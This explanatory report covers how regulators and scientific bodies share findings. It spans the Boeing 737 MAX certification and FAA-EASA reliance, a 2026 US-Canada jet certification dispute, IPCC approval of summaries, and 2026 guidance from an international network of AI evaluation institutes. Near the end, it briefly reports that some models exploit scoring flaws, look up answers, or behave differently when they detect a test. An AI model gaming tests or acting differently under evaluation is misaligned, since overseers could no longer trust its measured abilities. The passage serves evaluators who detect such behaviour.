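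The team found that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system and were so fragmented that it was hard to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking carefully enough that they still applied. One assumption was that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews on the accident flights did not.

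Another problem was the rule for changed aircraft, which lets a manufacturer update an old design without showing that the unaffected parts meet current standards. The FAA and Boeing had followed the rule, but it did not adequately address how multiple changes might interact. The team also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA.

Hart pointed out in his covering letter that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe, because regulations can't anticipate every way complex systems interact. This seriously limits reciprocal acceptance, in which authorities mainly share findings of compliance. If the rules omit a danger, a second authority can accept an accurate finding and still approve an unsafe aircraft.

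The team made 12 recommendations, although the FAA had not asked it to reach a consensus. The recommendations included adding FAA specialists, reviewing how each change affects the whole aircraft, and sharing as much safety information as possible after an accident. The FAA had not asked the team to decide whether the MAX should fly again. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the review as a blow to the FAA's long-established leadership among aviation authorities.

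### Europe's conditions for the return to service

Soon after the grounding, EASA set four conditions for the MAX's return, which Wings Magazine lists:

1. Investigators understood the two accidents sufficiently.
2. EASA had approved Boeing's design changes and made them mandatory.
3. EASA had completed its own extended review of the design.
4. MAX pilots had received adequate training.

EASA ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions before it cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to return to service. Its head, Patrick Ky, said the agency "did not rely on others to do this for us", MRO Business Today reported. EASA published its proposed requirements for a 28-day consultation and cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

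EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA but differed on some procedures. For instance, it let pilots switch off a false stall warning that shakes the control column. It also temporarily prohibited certain high-precision approaches. At EASA's insistence, Boeing promised to make further safety improvements later.

The matching design changes suggest that the FAA's second review was sound. However, EASA had pressed for solutions that met its own requirements while the FAA and Boeing were still working on the fix, so the two authorities' conclusions were not entirely independent.

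Other authorities made their own decisions. Canada allowed flights to resume in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not put the MAX back into passenger service until January 2023.

### Changes in law and practice

In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf. Before delegating findings on a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the underlying assumptions about how pilots will behave.

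These reforms help foreign authorities indirectly, because the FAA should now know more about the aircraft it certifies. Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same* reports that Ky said EASA would make its own assessments and become more involved in safety-critical systems, even though this would delay certification. He added that Boeing's next large aircraft, the 777X, had also raised questions about EASA's relationship with the FAA.

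The agreement itself has continued to reduce checks on routine work. In November 2020, the Bilateral Oversight Board extended the reduced involvement to all basic design changes. The 25% limit on technical validation, introduced in 2018, was still in the consolidated text of February 2025. In March 2026, EASA published a further letter on validating low-risk products.

These changes are compatible if EASA can use the time it saves on routine work to examine the riskiest systems. To do that, someone has to identify those systems correctly. Under the current procedures, MCAS could qualify for examination as a novel use of existing technology, but the FAA would still have to describe it accurately.

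### Did reliance fail?

The case against reliance is that it let one authority's mistake spread around the world. Airlines in dozens of countries bought the Boeing 737 MAX, whose certifying authority had not properly assessed MCAS, a system that could push the aircraft's nose down. The separate national approvals looked like independent checks, but much of the evidence behind them came from the same source. Foreign authorities that had kept the right to examine MCAS did not use that right effectively before the first crash or in the months between the first and the second.

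Separate approval allowed foreign authorities to ground the MAX before the FAA did, and allowed EASA to insist on its own design review before letting the aircraft return. Both would have been much harder under full mutual recognition, with no power to refuse.

The right to check therefore did not prevent the accidents, though it served as a restraint afterwards. Fully duplicating the review might have found the problem earlier, though not necessarily, because Boeing's documents would have misled EASA's engineers too. Duplication would also have been very expensive for the many aircraft that have no such flaw. It would probably be better for the validating authority to examine the few systems that can cause a crash, including their original assumptions and test data, even when the certifying authority considers those systems routine.

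### Trade pressure on Canadian certification

Reciprocal acceptance also depends on authorities being able to refuse a certificate for technical reasons. A dispute between the United States and Canada in early 2026 strained that ability.

On 29 January, President Donald Trump accused Canada of wrongly refusing to certify the G500, G600, G700 and G800 business jets made by the American company Gulfstream. He announced that the United States was "decertifying" all Canadian-made aircraft and threatened a 50% tariff on any sold in the country. The main target was Bombardier, Gulfstream's Canadian competitor. Fortune's *Trump expands trade war with Canada, threatening 50% aircraft tariff* (2026) reported that 150 of Bombardier's Global Express jets were registered in the United States.

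Trump had no direct legal authority to decertify the aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to decertify Canadian aircraft*. Decertification is normally the FAA's responsibility in the United States. He complained about how long Canada was taking and did not cite a safety problem with Canadian aircraft.

Canada's transport department responded on 3 February that it wanted to settle the outstanding issues while protecting safety and market access. Transport minister Steven MacKinnon said he did not interfere in certification, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026).

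Canada certified the Gulfstream G500 and G600 on 15 February, according to Global News' *Feds certify Gulfstream G500 and G600 jets* (2026). It certified the G700 and G800 on 23 February, which let the White House claim a win, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). All four approvals came within four weeks of Trump's threat.

MacKinnon denied that political pressure had driven the decisions and pointed out that Gulfstream had already applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 Jets, Closing Aviation Dispute With Washington*. The technical record partly supports him on the two older models, the G500 and G600. Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification* (2026) notes that Canada approved a special condition for them, on flying without normal electrical power, on 10 December 2025, seven weeks before Trump's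 post.

The G700 and G800 are harder to judge because the FAA's own approval of them was conditional. Gulfstream had not yet shown that their fuel systems would work properly in conditions where ice might form. The Canadian radio station 620 CKRM reported that a temporary exemption from 2024 gave the company until the end of 2026 to show this. Canada therefore approved both aircraft before the FAA's deadline for that evidence.

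Canada may have had good technical reasons to accept the exemption, as the FAA had. But a refusal would have put Canada's largest aircraft manufacturer at risk of losing access to its biggest market for private jets. Even if Canadian engineers ignored the threat, foreign authorities and passengers have less reason to treat the approval as independent evidence that the jets are safe.

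## How do governments and scientists agree on an IPCC assessment?

The IPCC gives governments a formal role in wording the summaries of its reports, and they must agree on the summaries by consensus. Aviation authorities, by contrast, try to keep politicians out of their technical findings.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member countries, according to *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. Member governments elect a group of scientists, the Bureau, to lead the work. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Each group writes a report, and a shorter Synthesis Report then combines the three. The IPCC finished its first assessment in 1990 and its sixth in 2023.

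### From outline to final draft

An assessment starts with an outline. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate experts, and the Bureau picks some of them to draft the outline. The governments then agree on the report's scope and decide whether it should go ahead. This gives them early influence, because a question missing from the outline is unlikely to get a chapter. Governments approved the outlines of the sixth assessment's three main reports in September 2017.

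Governments also nominate authors, but the Bureau chooses them and can consider people whom governments did not nominate. It looks for a range of expertise and a balance of regions, sexes and experience. For the sixth assessment, it chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees. Governments are sometimes unhappy with its choices. In March 2026, Russia complained that the selection for the seventh assessment had been unfair to it.

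The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed papers. They may also use reports from governments and industry, provided they check the quality of these sources themselves. There are then three rounds of review:

1. Experts comment on the first draft. Anyone with relevant expertise can volunteer.
2. Experts and governments comment on the second draft and on a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, which sets out the main findings.
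3. Governments comment on the final version of the summary.

Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have considered every comment. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes all the comments along with the authors' replies.

The IPCC's own counts for the sixth assessment show how large the task is.

| | Physical science (2021) | Impacts (2022) | Mitigation (2022) |
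|---|---|---|---|
| Authors and review editors | 234 | 270 | 278 |
| Further contributing authors | 517 | 675 | 354 |
| Works cited | Over 14,000 | Over 34,000 | Over 18,000 |
| Comments, first round | 23,462 | 16,348 | 21,703 |
| Comments, second round | 51,387 | 40,293 | 32,555 |
| Comments, third round | 3,158 | 5,777 | 4,954 |
| Total comments | 78,007 | 62,418 | 59,212 |

The three reports drew 199,637 comments, or about 255 for each author and review editor. Nearly all of these people were unpaid volunteers with other jobs. They had to respond to every comment but did not have to agree with it.

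### Three levels of endorsement

Governments endorse different parts of an assessment in different ways, and the IPCC has a separate word for each.

| Level | What governments do | Which text |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree on every line | Every Summary for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Agree section by section, roughly a page at a time | The longer part of the Synthesis Report; overview chapters of reports on methods |
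| Acceptance | Endorse the text as a whole, without negotiating its wording | The full chapters and Technical Summary of each working group's report |

Acceptance means that governments consider the chapters a comprehensive, objective and balanced account of the subject, but not that they have agreed to each sentence. Most of an assessment, including nearly all the detailed evidence, gets only acceptance, the lightest form of endorsement.

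According to an IPCC fact sheet, once governments have approved the summary, authors may change the chapters only to make them consistent with it, apart from minor editing. They must list these changes in writing. The rule makes sense if the summary already reflects the chapters and delegates have only made the wording clearer. Authors attend the session to make sure of that. But the rule can look backwards and is easy to attack. After the 1995 session, one chapter's authors revised it, partly to match the agreed summary. The physicist Frederick Seitz accused them in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting the review process. They replied that they had followed the IPCC's rules and that the changes answered reviewers' comments.

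### Calibrated language

Delegates could argue at length about words such as "probably", so the IPCC uses calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary for how sure the authors are. *Uncertainty* (O'Reilly, 2022) traces its history in a chapter of a critical study of the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme. Only the physical scientists used such terms in the first assessment. All three working groups used them by the fourth, in 2007, but each could choose its own approach. The fifth and sixth assessments shared one set of instructions, which contains two scales.

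The first scale expresses confidence. Author teams rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. Together, the two ratings lead to a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement the least. There is no formula for the cases in between, so each chapter's team has to settle on a level by discussion.

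The second scale expresses likelihood. The IPCC uses it when it can estimate the probability of an outcome from statistics, models or a formal survey of experts.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC authors can add intermediate terms such as "extremely likely", which means 95–100%. The ranges overlap because each of the stronger terms sets only a minimum probability, so anything very likely is also likely. Authors are supposed to use the strongest term they can defend.

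The 2021 summary on physical science uses both scales in one sentence. It states that the Arctic is "virtually certain" to continue warming more than the world as a whole, and that there is "high confidence" it will warm at more than twice the global rate.

The first part is supported by several kinds of evidence: decades of temperature records, climate models, and well-understood physical causes, such as the loss of ice that would otherwise reflect sunlight. Because all of this evidence agreed, the IPCC could put the probability at 99% or more. The second part makes a more specific claim about the size of the difference. The evidence for it was still strong enough for "high confidence", the second-highest level, but the IPCC gave no probability. "High confidence" describes the strength of the case and does not correspond to a percentage such as 80% or 90%.

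Many readers do not know that the IPCC assigns percentage ranges to terms such as "very likely". The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found in 2009 that members of the public took "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean something much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the percentages beside the words reduced this misunderstanding.

Calibrated language can also hide a danger that nobody knows how to quantify. The 2007 assessment projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. It noted that this range left out a possible rapid acceleration in ice sheet flow, because its authors could not agree on how to estimate it. A planner who relied only on the range would have built a sea wall too low if the ice moved quickly. The later instructions urged authors to describe unlikely but severe outcomes too. The 2021 summary warned, with low confidence,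 that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions.

### How delegates change the summary

At an approval session, the chair puts a sentence on a screen and asks for comments. A delegate who objects can suggest different wording, and the authors say whether the chapter supports it. If the argument continues, the chair sends the sentence to a smaller group and moves to the next one. More than 650 people from 135 countries registered for the session on the sixth assessment's Synthesis Report, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). The session ran two days over, and some delegates from poorer countries had to leave before the end.

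The best-documented changes come from the session on physical science in July and August 2021. The draft of the opening finding said that human influence had unequivocally warmed the climate system. Saudi Arabia objected to "unequivocally", and India argued that confidence in human influence differed between the air, the sea and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, answered that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. The delegates eventually settled on this wording:

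"It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land."

The new sentence keeps the strongest word from the old one. It names three parts of the climate system instead of referring to the whole, but it is arguably clearer, and the next sentence of the summary covers ice and living things.

O'Reilly recounts that Saudi Arabia intervened on calibrated language more persistently than any other country at that session. Its delegates often asked to delete statements that the authors could not quantify or clarify. The chapter treats this as a cynical use of scientific precision to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings. But some of the objections were fair. In one passage, Saudi Arabia preferred "main" to "dominant" because "dominant" had no agreed meaning. The published summary uses "main driver" and defines it as a cause of more than half the change, which is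 an improvement.

Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain", and not a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors explained that natural variation could temporarily mask the difference, so they kept the phrase.

In a 2016 paper in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of several IPCC summaries. Government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments, as delegates asked for explanations and qualifications. But politically sensitive passages on which governments could not agree tended to shrink.

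In 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the fifth assessment's summary on limiting climate change. They removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the grouping might affect who had to pay for cuts. They also deleted much of the section on international co-operation. Robert Stavins, an American economist who had led the chapter that section summarised, complained in an open letter that the session had sacrificed scientific integrity for political credibility. The chapter stayed intact, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

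Authors told the researcher Scott Janzwood that they anticipate delegates' objections when they choose what to put in the summary. They may leave out a contentious finding, and keep it only in the chapters, because defending it would take up too much of the session. Comparing drafts won't reveal these omissions, so it probably understates how much approval affects the text.

### Does approval weaken the findings?

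Critics argue that the need for consensus gives every government a veto, including those that export oil. The published record suggests that this veto rarely makes a finding false, since the scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the evidence, but it does make some findings vaguer and removes others. The affected findings are mostly about responsibility and money, where a government might most want an agreed answer.

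The IPCC replies that endorsement gives a report its authority. A government that has agreed to every sentence in effect co-owns the report, and can't easily claim later that foreign scientists imposed the conclusions on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, similarly argues in *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* that the assessments give governments "a shared set of facts" for their negotiations.

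In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of global warming. The United States joined the consensus but said that acceptance did not mean it endorsed the specific findings. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" without taking a position on its contents.

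Co-ownership plainly did not oblige these four governments to act on the report or even to praise it. But they argued over a verb and did not try to renegotiate the science, which is a modest success for the approval procedure. Without approval, the talks might have had to begin by arguing over whether the report was right. The drawback is that the summary may omit things its authors think important, which seems acceptable as long as the chapters remain outside the negotiation.

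### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake was in one of those chapters. The 2007 report on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if they continued to shrink at the current rate. This was physically implausible because the glaciers were typically thinning by less than a metre a year. At that rate they would lose under 30 metres by 2035, and many are far thicker than that.

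The authors had taken the date from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had relied on a 1999 *New Scientist* article that reported comments by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. No peer-reviewed study supported the date. An earlier scientific report had suggested that glaciers outside the polar regions might shrink drastically by 2350, and somebody may have transposed the digits.

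Japan's government asked during the review how certain the claim about the glaciers was meant to be, but the claim stayed in the report. When an Indian government paper disputed the IPCC's account of the glaciers in late 2009, the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted in January 2010 that the estimate was poorly substantiated and expressed regret.

The claim was not in the Summary for Policymakers, so no delegate had to agree to it. It was one sentence in a report of nearly a thousand pages, which governments had accepted as a whole. Delegates might well have asked for its source if the authors had proposed it for the summary.

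The UN Secretary-General and Pachauri then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its August 2010 report found the process successful overall but weak in several places. Review editors did not always ensure that authors dealt properly with comments. The working group on impacts had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them, and in others that were too vague to disprove.

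The IPCC adopted many of the recommendations over the next two years. It tightened its guidance on sources outside peer-reviewed journals and strengthened the role of review editors. It introduced a conflict-of-interest policy and an executive committee to handle urgent matters between sessions. Anyone can now report a suspected error, and the IPCC follows a set procedure to investigate it and publish any correction. The council also recommended that all three working groups rate evidence and agreement, which became the basis of the confidence scale.

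The reforms addressed the failures that let the glacier claim through, but they still depend on volunteers noticing one bad citation among tens of thousands. The error took more than two years to correct, and it became public mainly through outside scientists and journalists.

### Published research only

The IPCC works only from published research. Its authors can compare a measurement they doubt with other published ones, but they can't send someone to take it again, as the IAEA can. If nobody has studied a question, they can only report the gap. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI also review existing evidence, so they have the same limitation.

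This also makes the IPCC slow. The physical science report of August 2021 considered only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January that year. A paper accepted the next day could not be included until the seventh assessment, whose physical science report is unlikely to appear before April 2028, more than seven years later. The IPCC can produce a special report on a narrower subject faster. The one on 1.5°C of warming took about two and a half years from the decision to write it.

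The IPCC's pace suits a subject in which the main conclusions have grown firmer over decades. It would be much too slow for a finding that governments needed within weeks. Even on climate change, governments now disagree about whether the next reports should arrive in time for a particular decision.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Under the Paris Agreement, governments periodically assess their collective progress on climate change in a "global stocktake". The second one ends at a UN summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the IPCC to finish all three main reports of its seventh assessment by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this timeline, as Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. They argue that a longer schedule would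 protect scientific rigour and give countries with few experts more time to review the drafts.

Both positions fit the countries' interests. Island states want the summit to have the strongest possible evidence, and oil exporters may be happy for it to have less. But the concern about capacity is real, because a small ministry may have only one or two people to read thousands of pages.

Governments failed for the sixth time to agree on the timetable at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, but they narrowed the choice to four options. Bomzan (2026) lists these in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

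| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase finishes in June 2028, so only the physical science report would be ready for it under any of the four. The dispute is about whether the other two reports appear before the political decisions at the summit. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that this would require a decision by the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting.

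The dispute extended to the budget because some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to assume a particular timetable. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat cannot spend even the money it has. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session reports that governments met again online in early December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to.

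The IPCC welcomed the "constructive tone" of the talks in its press release. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the release optimistic and even misleading, because work would continue under very difficult conditions. Governments put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea estimates that this is too late for all three reports to appear by the end of 2028.

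Other business has stalled too. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, governments could not approve the minutes of their three previous meetings because they disagreed about whether to record which countries had said what. Saudi Arabia and India also demanded that the physical science group delete an account of a scientific workshop on tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly). Saudi Arabia maintained that governments had to approve the account line by line before it could be attached to a progress report. Skea refused to delete it. If governments could vet the scientists' workshops, the separation between the negotiated summary and the independent chapters would begin to weaken.

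### The United States and the panel

The United States helped approve every summary in the sixth assessment but has since turned against the IPCC. In February 2025 it missed a session for the first time in the panel's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The US government also barred about ten American support staff for the mitigation group from IPCC work.

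On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other organisations as soon as possible. The order, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), describes membership of these bodies as contrary to American interests and does not dispute any scientific finding. Co-ownership of a text does little to prevent such a withdrawal, because a government can leave the institution without having to explain which of the sentences it approved are wrong.

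The IPCC has no treaty of its own, and any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part. In practice, US withdrawal means the country stops attending and paying, and a later president could reverse it by sending a delegation. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin still counted 195 member countries in March 2026. At that month's session, the American scientist Kate Calvin, who had missed the February 2025 meeting, presented the mitigation group's progress report as its co-chair.

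The loss of American money may be harder to repair. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions since 1988, more than 53 million Swiss francs, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*. That is over four times as much as the EU, the next-largest direct contributor. Spending already exceeds income, and projections presented in Bangkok showed the IPCC's trust fund running out by 2028, just as the main reports come up for approval. If American delegates stay away from those sessions, they cannot block any of the text, but their government will not have agreed to it either.

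## What have governments jointly concluded about AI so far?

Independent experts write the two main international reviews of AI research, and governments don't approve either one line by line, as they do an IPCC summary. Governments work together more directly through a network of AI institutes, but its members have mostly agreed on how to test models rather than on the results. The clearest joint results on named models came from only two countries, the United States and Britain, in late 2024.

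### The founding of the Network

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the plan for a network of AI safety institutes at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Italy and Germany signed the founding statement and were potential members, but Kenya took the last place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. China, home to several leading AI developers, is not a member.

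The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. In its mission statement, the network promised "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". Its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) added that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many kinds of expert, repeated over time, and reproducible. To make an assessment actionable, governments might decide in advance how much risk they would tolerate, so that a test result could lead to a particular safeguard.

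The statement set no such level. It left open the possibility of joint risk assessments, but each member remained free to run, apply and adapt its own.

The members had also finished a first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. American, British and Singaporean experts led the test, which covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model makes things up about material it has been given. According to *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the exercise showed how much small differences in method can affect the results. Its purpose was to learn about joint testing, and later exercises had much the same aim.

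### The change of name

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to changing priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cited a draft document that called the change a "re-focus".

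The two largest institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Canada and Singapore still have safety institutes.

The Network's aim changed along with its name. In 2024 its members wanted a shared understanding of risks, and now they want internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do. The new aim is narrower and probably easier to achieve, because governments that disagree about how much to fear a model can still agree on how to count its correct answers. But it also moves the Network further from any joint statement that a model is dangerous.

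Members also describe the Network's purpose differently. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, presented it as a way to build public trust. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Given that last aim, the US government is unlikely to want China to join.

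### What the members agreed in February 2026

In February 2026, the members published eight areas of consensus. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute, sets them out:

1. Decide what an evaluation is for before designing or running it.
2. Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Match the model's settings to the purpose, which may be to find its best performance or to see how it does in ordinary use.
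4. Check for errors in both the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. Describe each evaluation separately in the report.
6. Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
7. Take steps to make the results robust and generalisable, and include estimates of uncertainty.
8. Consider how the model performs in different languages and cultures.

NIST called this a "preliminary consensus" and noted that it reflected much of CAISI's own work. Few competent testers would object to anything on the list. The list is still useful because an institute that publishes a score with no margin of error is now ignoring advice that its own government helped write.

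The five questions the members left open are more revealing. By July, four institutes had published papers on parts of these questions, but the papers represent the views of individual members.

| Question left open in February | Later paper |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators start with a "risk model", a theory of how an ability could lead to harm? | EU AI Office, on the opportunities or risks a test addresses |
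| What should they do first when money, staff and time are short? | France |
| What information should they share? | Canada |
| How flexible should report templates be? | No separate paper, though Canada favours flexible ones |
| How should they test whole AI systems and not only models? | Singapore |

The question about risk models matters most for governments. If a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, nobody can tell whether that is alarming without some account of what a would-be attacker lacks and how those answers would help. Some members pointed out that an evaluation need not measure risk, and many public tests don't, but a government worried about biological weapons would need one that does.

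### The best practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company that made the model. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and assumes that the evaluator will use an existing test, usually called a benchmark. Much of it builds on draft guidance from NIST.

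Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is better at virology than its predecessor. The evaluator should first write down the purpose, in this case a comparison, and then define exactly what the test will measure. "Ability to answer graduate-level virology questions" is a usable definition, but it limits what the evaluator can claim, since a high score does not show that the model could guide someone through laboratory work. If the questions also test another skill, such as reading long English passages, the evaluator should measure that skill separately.

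The next step is to survey the available benchmarks, read some of the questions, and record what each test is meant to measure and whether it does. A benchmark on which both models score 98% is of little use because it can no longer separate strong models. One with very few questions will give an imprecise result. If the questions have been on the internet for years, the models may have seen them in training and score higher than they would on new ones. Scores from human experts help show whether a model's result is good or poor.

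The Network also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour tests that a machine can mark easily, such as multiple-choice questions, over tests that measure what they want to know. Evaluators should therefore compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.

### Comparability and elicitation

Two evaluators, or one evaluator testing two models, can compare results only if they hold the right things constant. The Network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator marks them. The marking should always be the same, but whether the prompts and settings should be too depends on the question.

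If the new model does best with short instructions and the old one with long instructions, giving both the short version would exaggerate the improvement. An evaluator who wants to know what each model can do at its best should adapt the instructions to each. Fairness is then harder to check than with identical prompts, because it is difficult to show that the evaluator tried equally hard with both models. The Network therefore recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried, why they changed it and what happened.

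Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the model does well on particular questions may end up with a prompt that suits only those questions. The Network calls tuning on the same questions that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

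- two to five questions for getting to know how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which the evaluator should not look at until the adjustments are finished

With a benchmark of 200 questions, the evaluator might use 4 to explore, 150 to tune and 46 for the final score. If the model gets half of the 46 right, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, compared with ±7 if all 200 had counted. Leaving out the other 154 questions protects the score from one kind of error but makes it less precise. The Network treats these proportions as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions could set aside many more for the final score.

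Evaluators should also record how much reasoning effort they allowed the model, which company's servers ran it, and whether its safeguards were on. The same model can perform differently on different servers, for instance if one provider runs a compressed version to save money. To catch such faults, evaluators should compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap. This check is practical, but it could make the evaluation less independent, because evaluators may look much harder for mistakes when their results disagree with the developer's.

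Test results can also be unreliable because some models find the answers online or exploit a flaw in the scoring, and some behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The Network advises evaluators to search transcripts for both problems and to report any case where a model mentions being tested. It acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet have a good way to measure this.

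### What the document leaves out

The document excludes most of the tests that bear directly on dangerous capabilities.

| Outside the document's scope | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI agents | Whether a model can carry out a long task with tools, such as breaking into a network |
| Safeguard testing | Whether a determined user can get past a model's protections |
| Human uplift studies | Whether people do better at a harmful task with the model than with, say, an internet search |
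| Expert capability assessment | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level |
| Propensity evaluations | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way |
| Open-world evaluations | An emerging field that the Network leaves to other researchers |
| Building new evaluations | How to test an ability that no existing benchmark covers |
| Interpretation of results | What a score means |

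The Network notes that much of its advice also applies to agents, and that other organisations have published guidance on several of these subjects. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will focus particularly on agents next. Starting with automated tests was reasonable because new evaluators are likely to run them first.

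The last exclusion is the most serious for governments that want to share findings, because two institutes could get the same score and still disagree about whether the model has a dangerous capability. Drug regulators also disagree over shared evidence, but ICH has at least settled how to run the trials. AI institutes have only begun to settle how to run their tests, and they have no agreed procedure for judging from the results whether a model has a dangerous capability.

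### What evaluators should publish

A government that did not run a test needs enough information to judge whether to believe the result. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED Canada) proposes that evaluators publish as much as they safely can. At a minimum, they should explain the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, and the limits of the results. They should also disclose any relationship with the developer.

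The Canadian institute wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval, and gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%. If a second model scored 87, the scores alone would not justify calling it more capable, because the 4-point gap is smaller than the gap's standard error of about 5 points.

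The institute would withhold three kinds of material. The first is questions about making weapons or attacking computers, which could help someone do either. The second is details of successful jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, because they would give attackers instructions. The third is a large share of the harmless questions, which evaluators should keep private because questions lose their value as tests if developers train new models on them.

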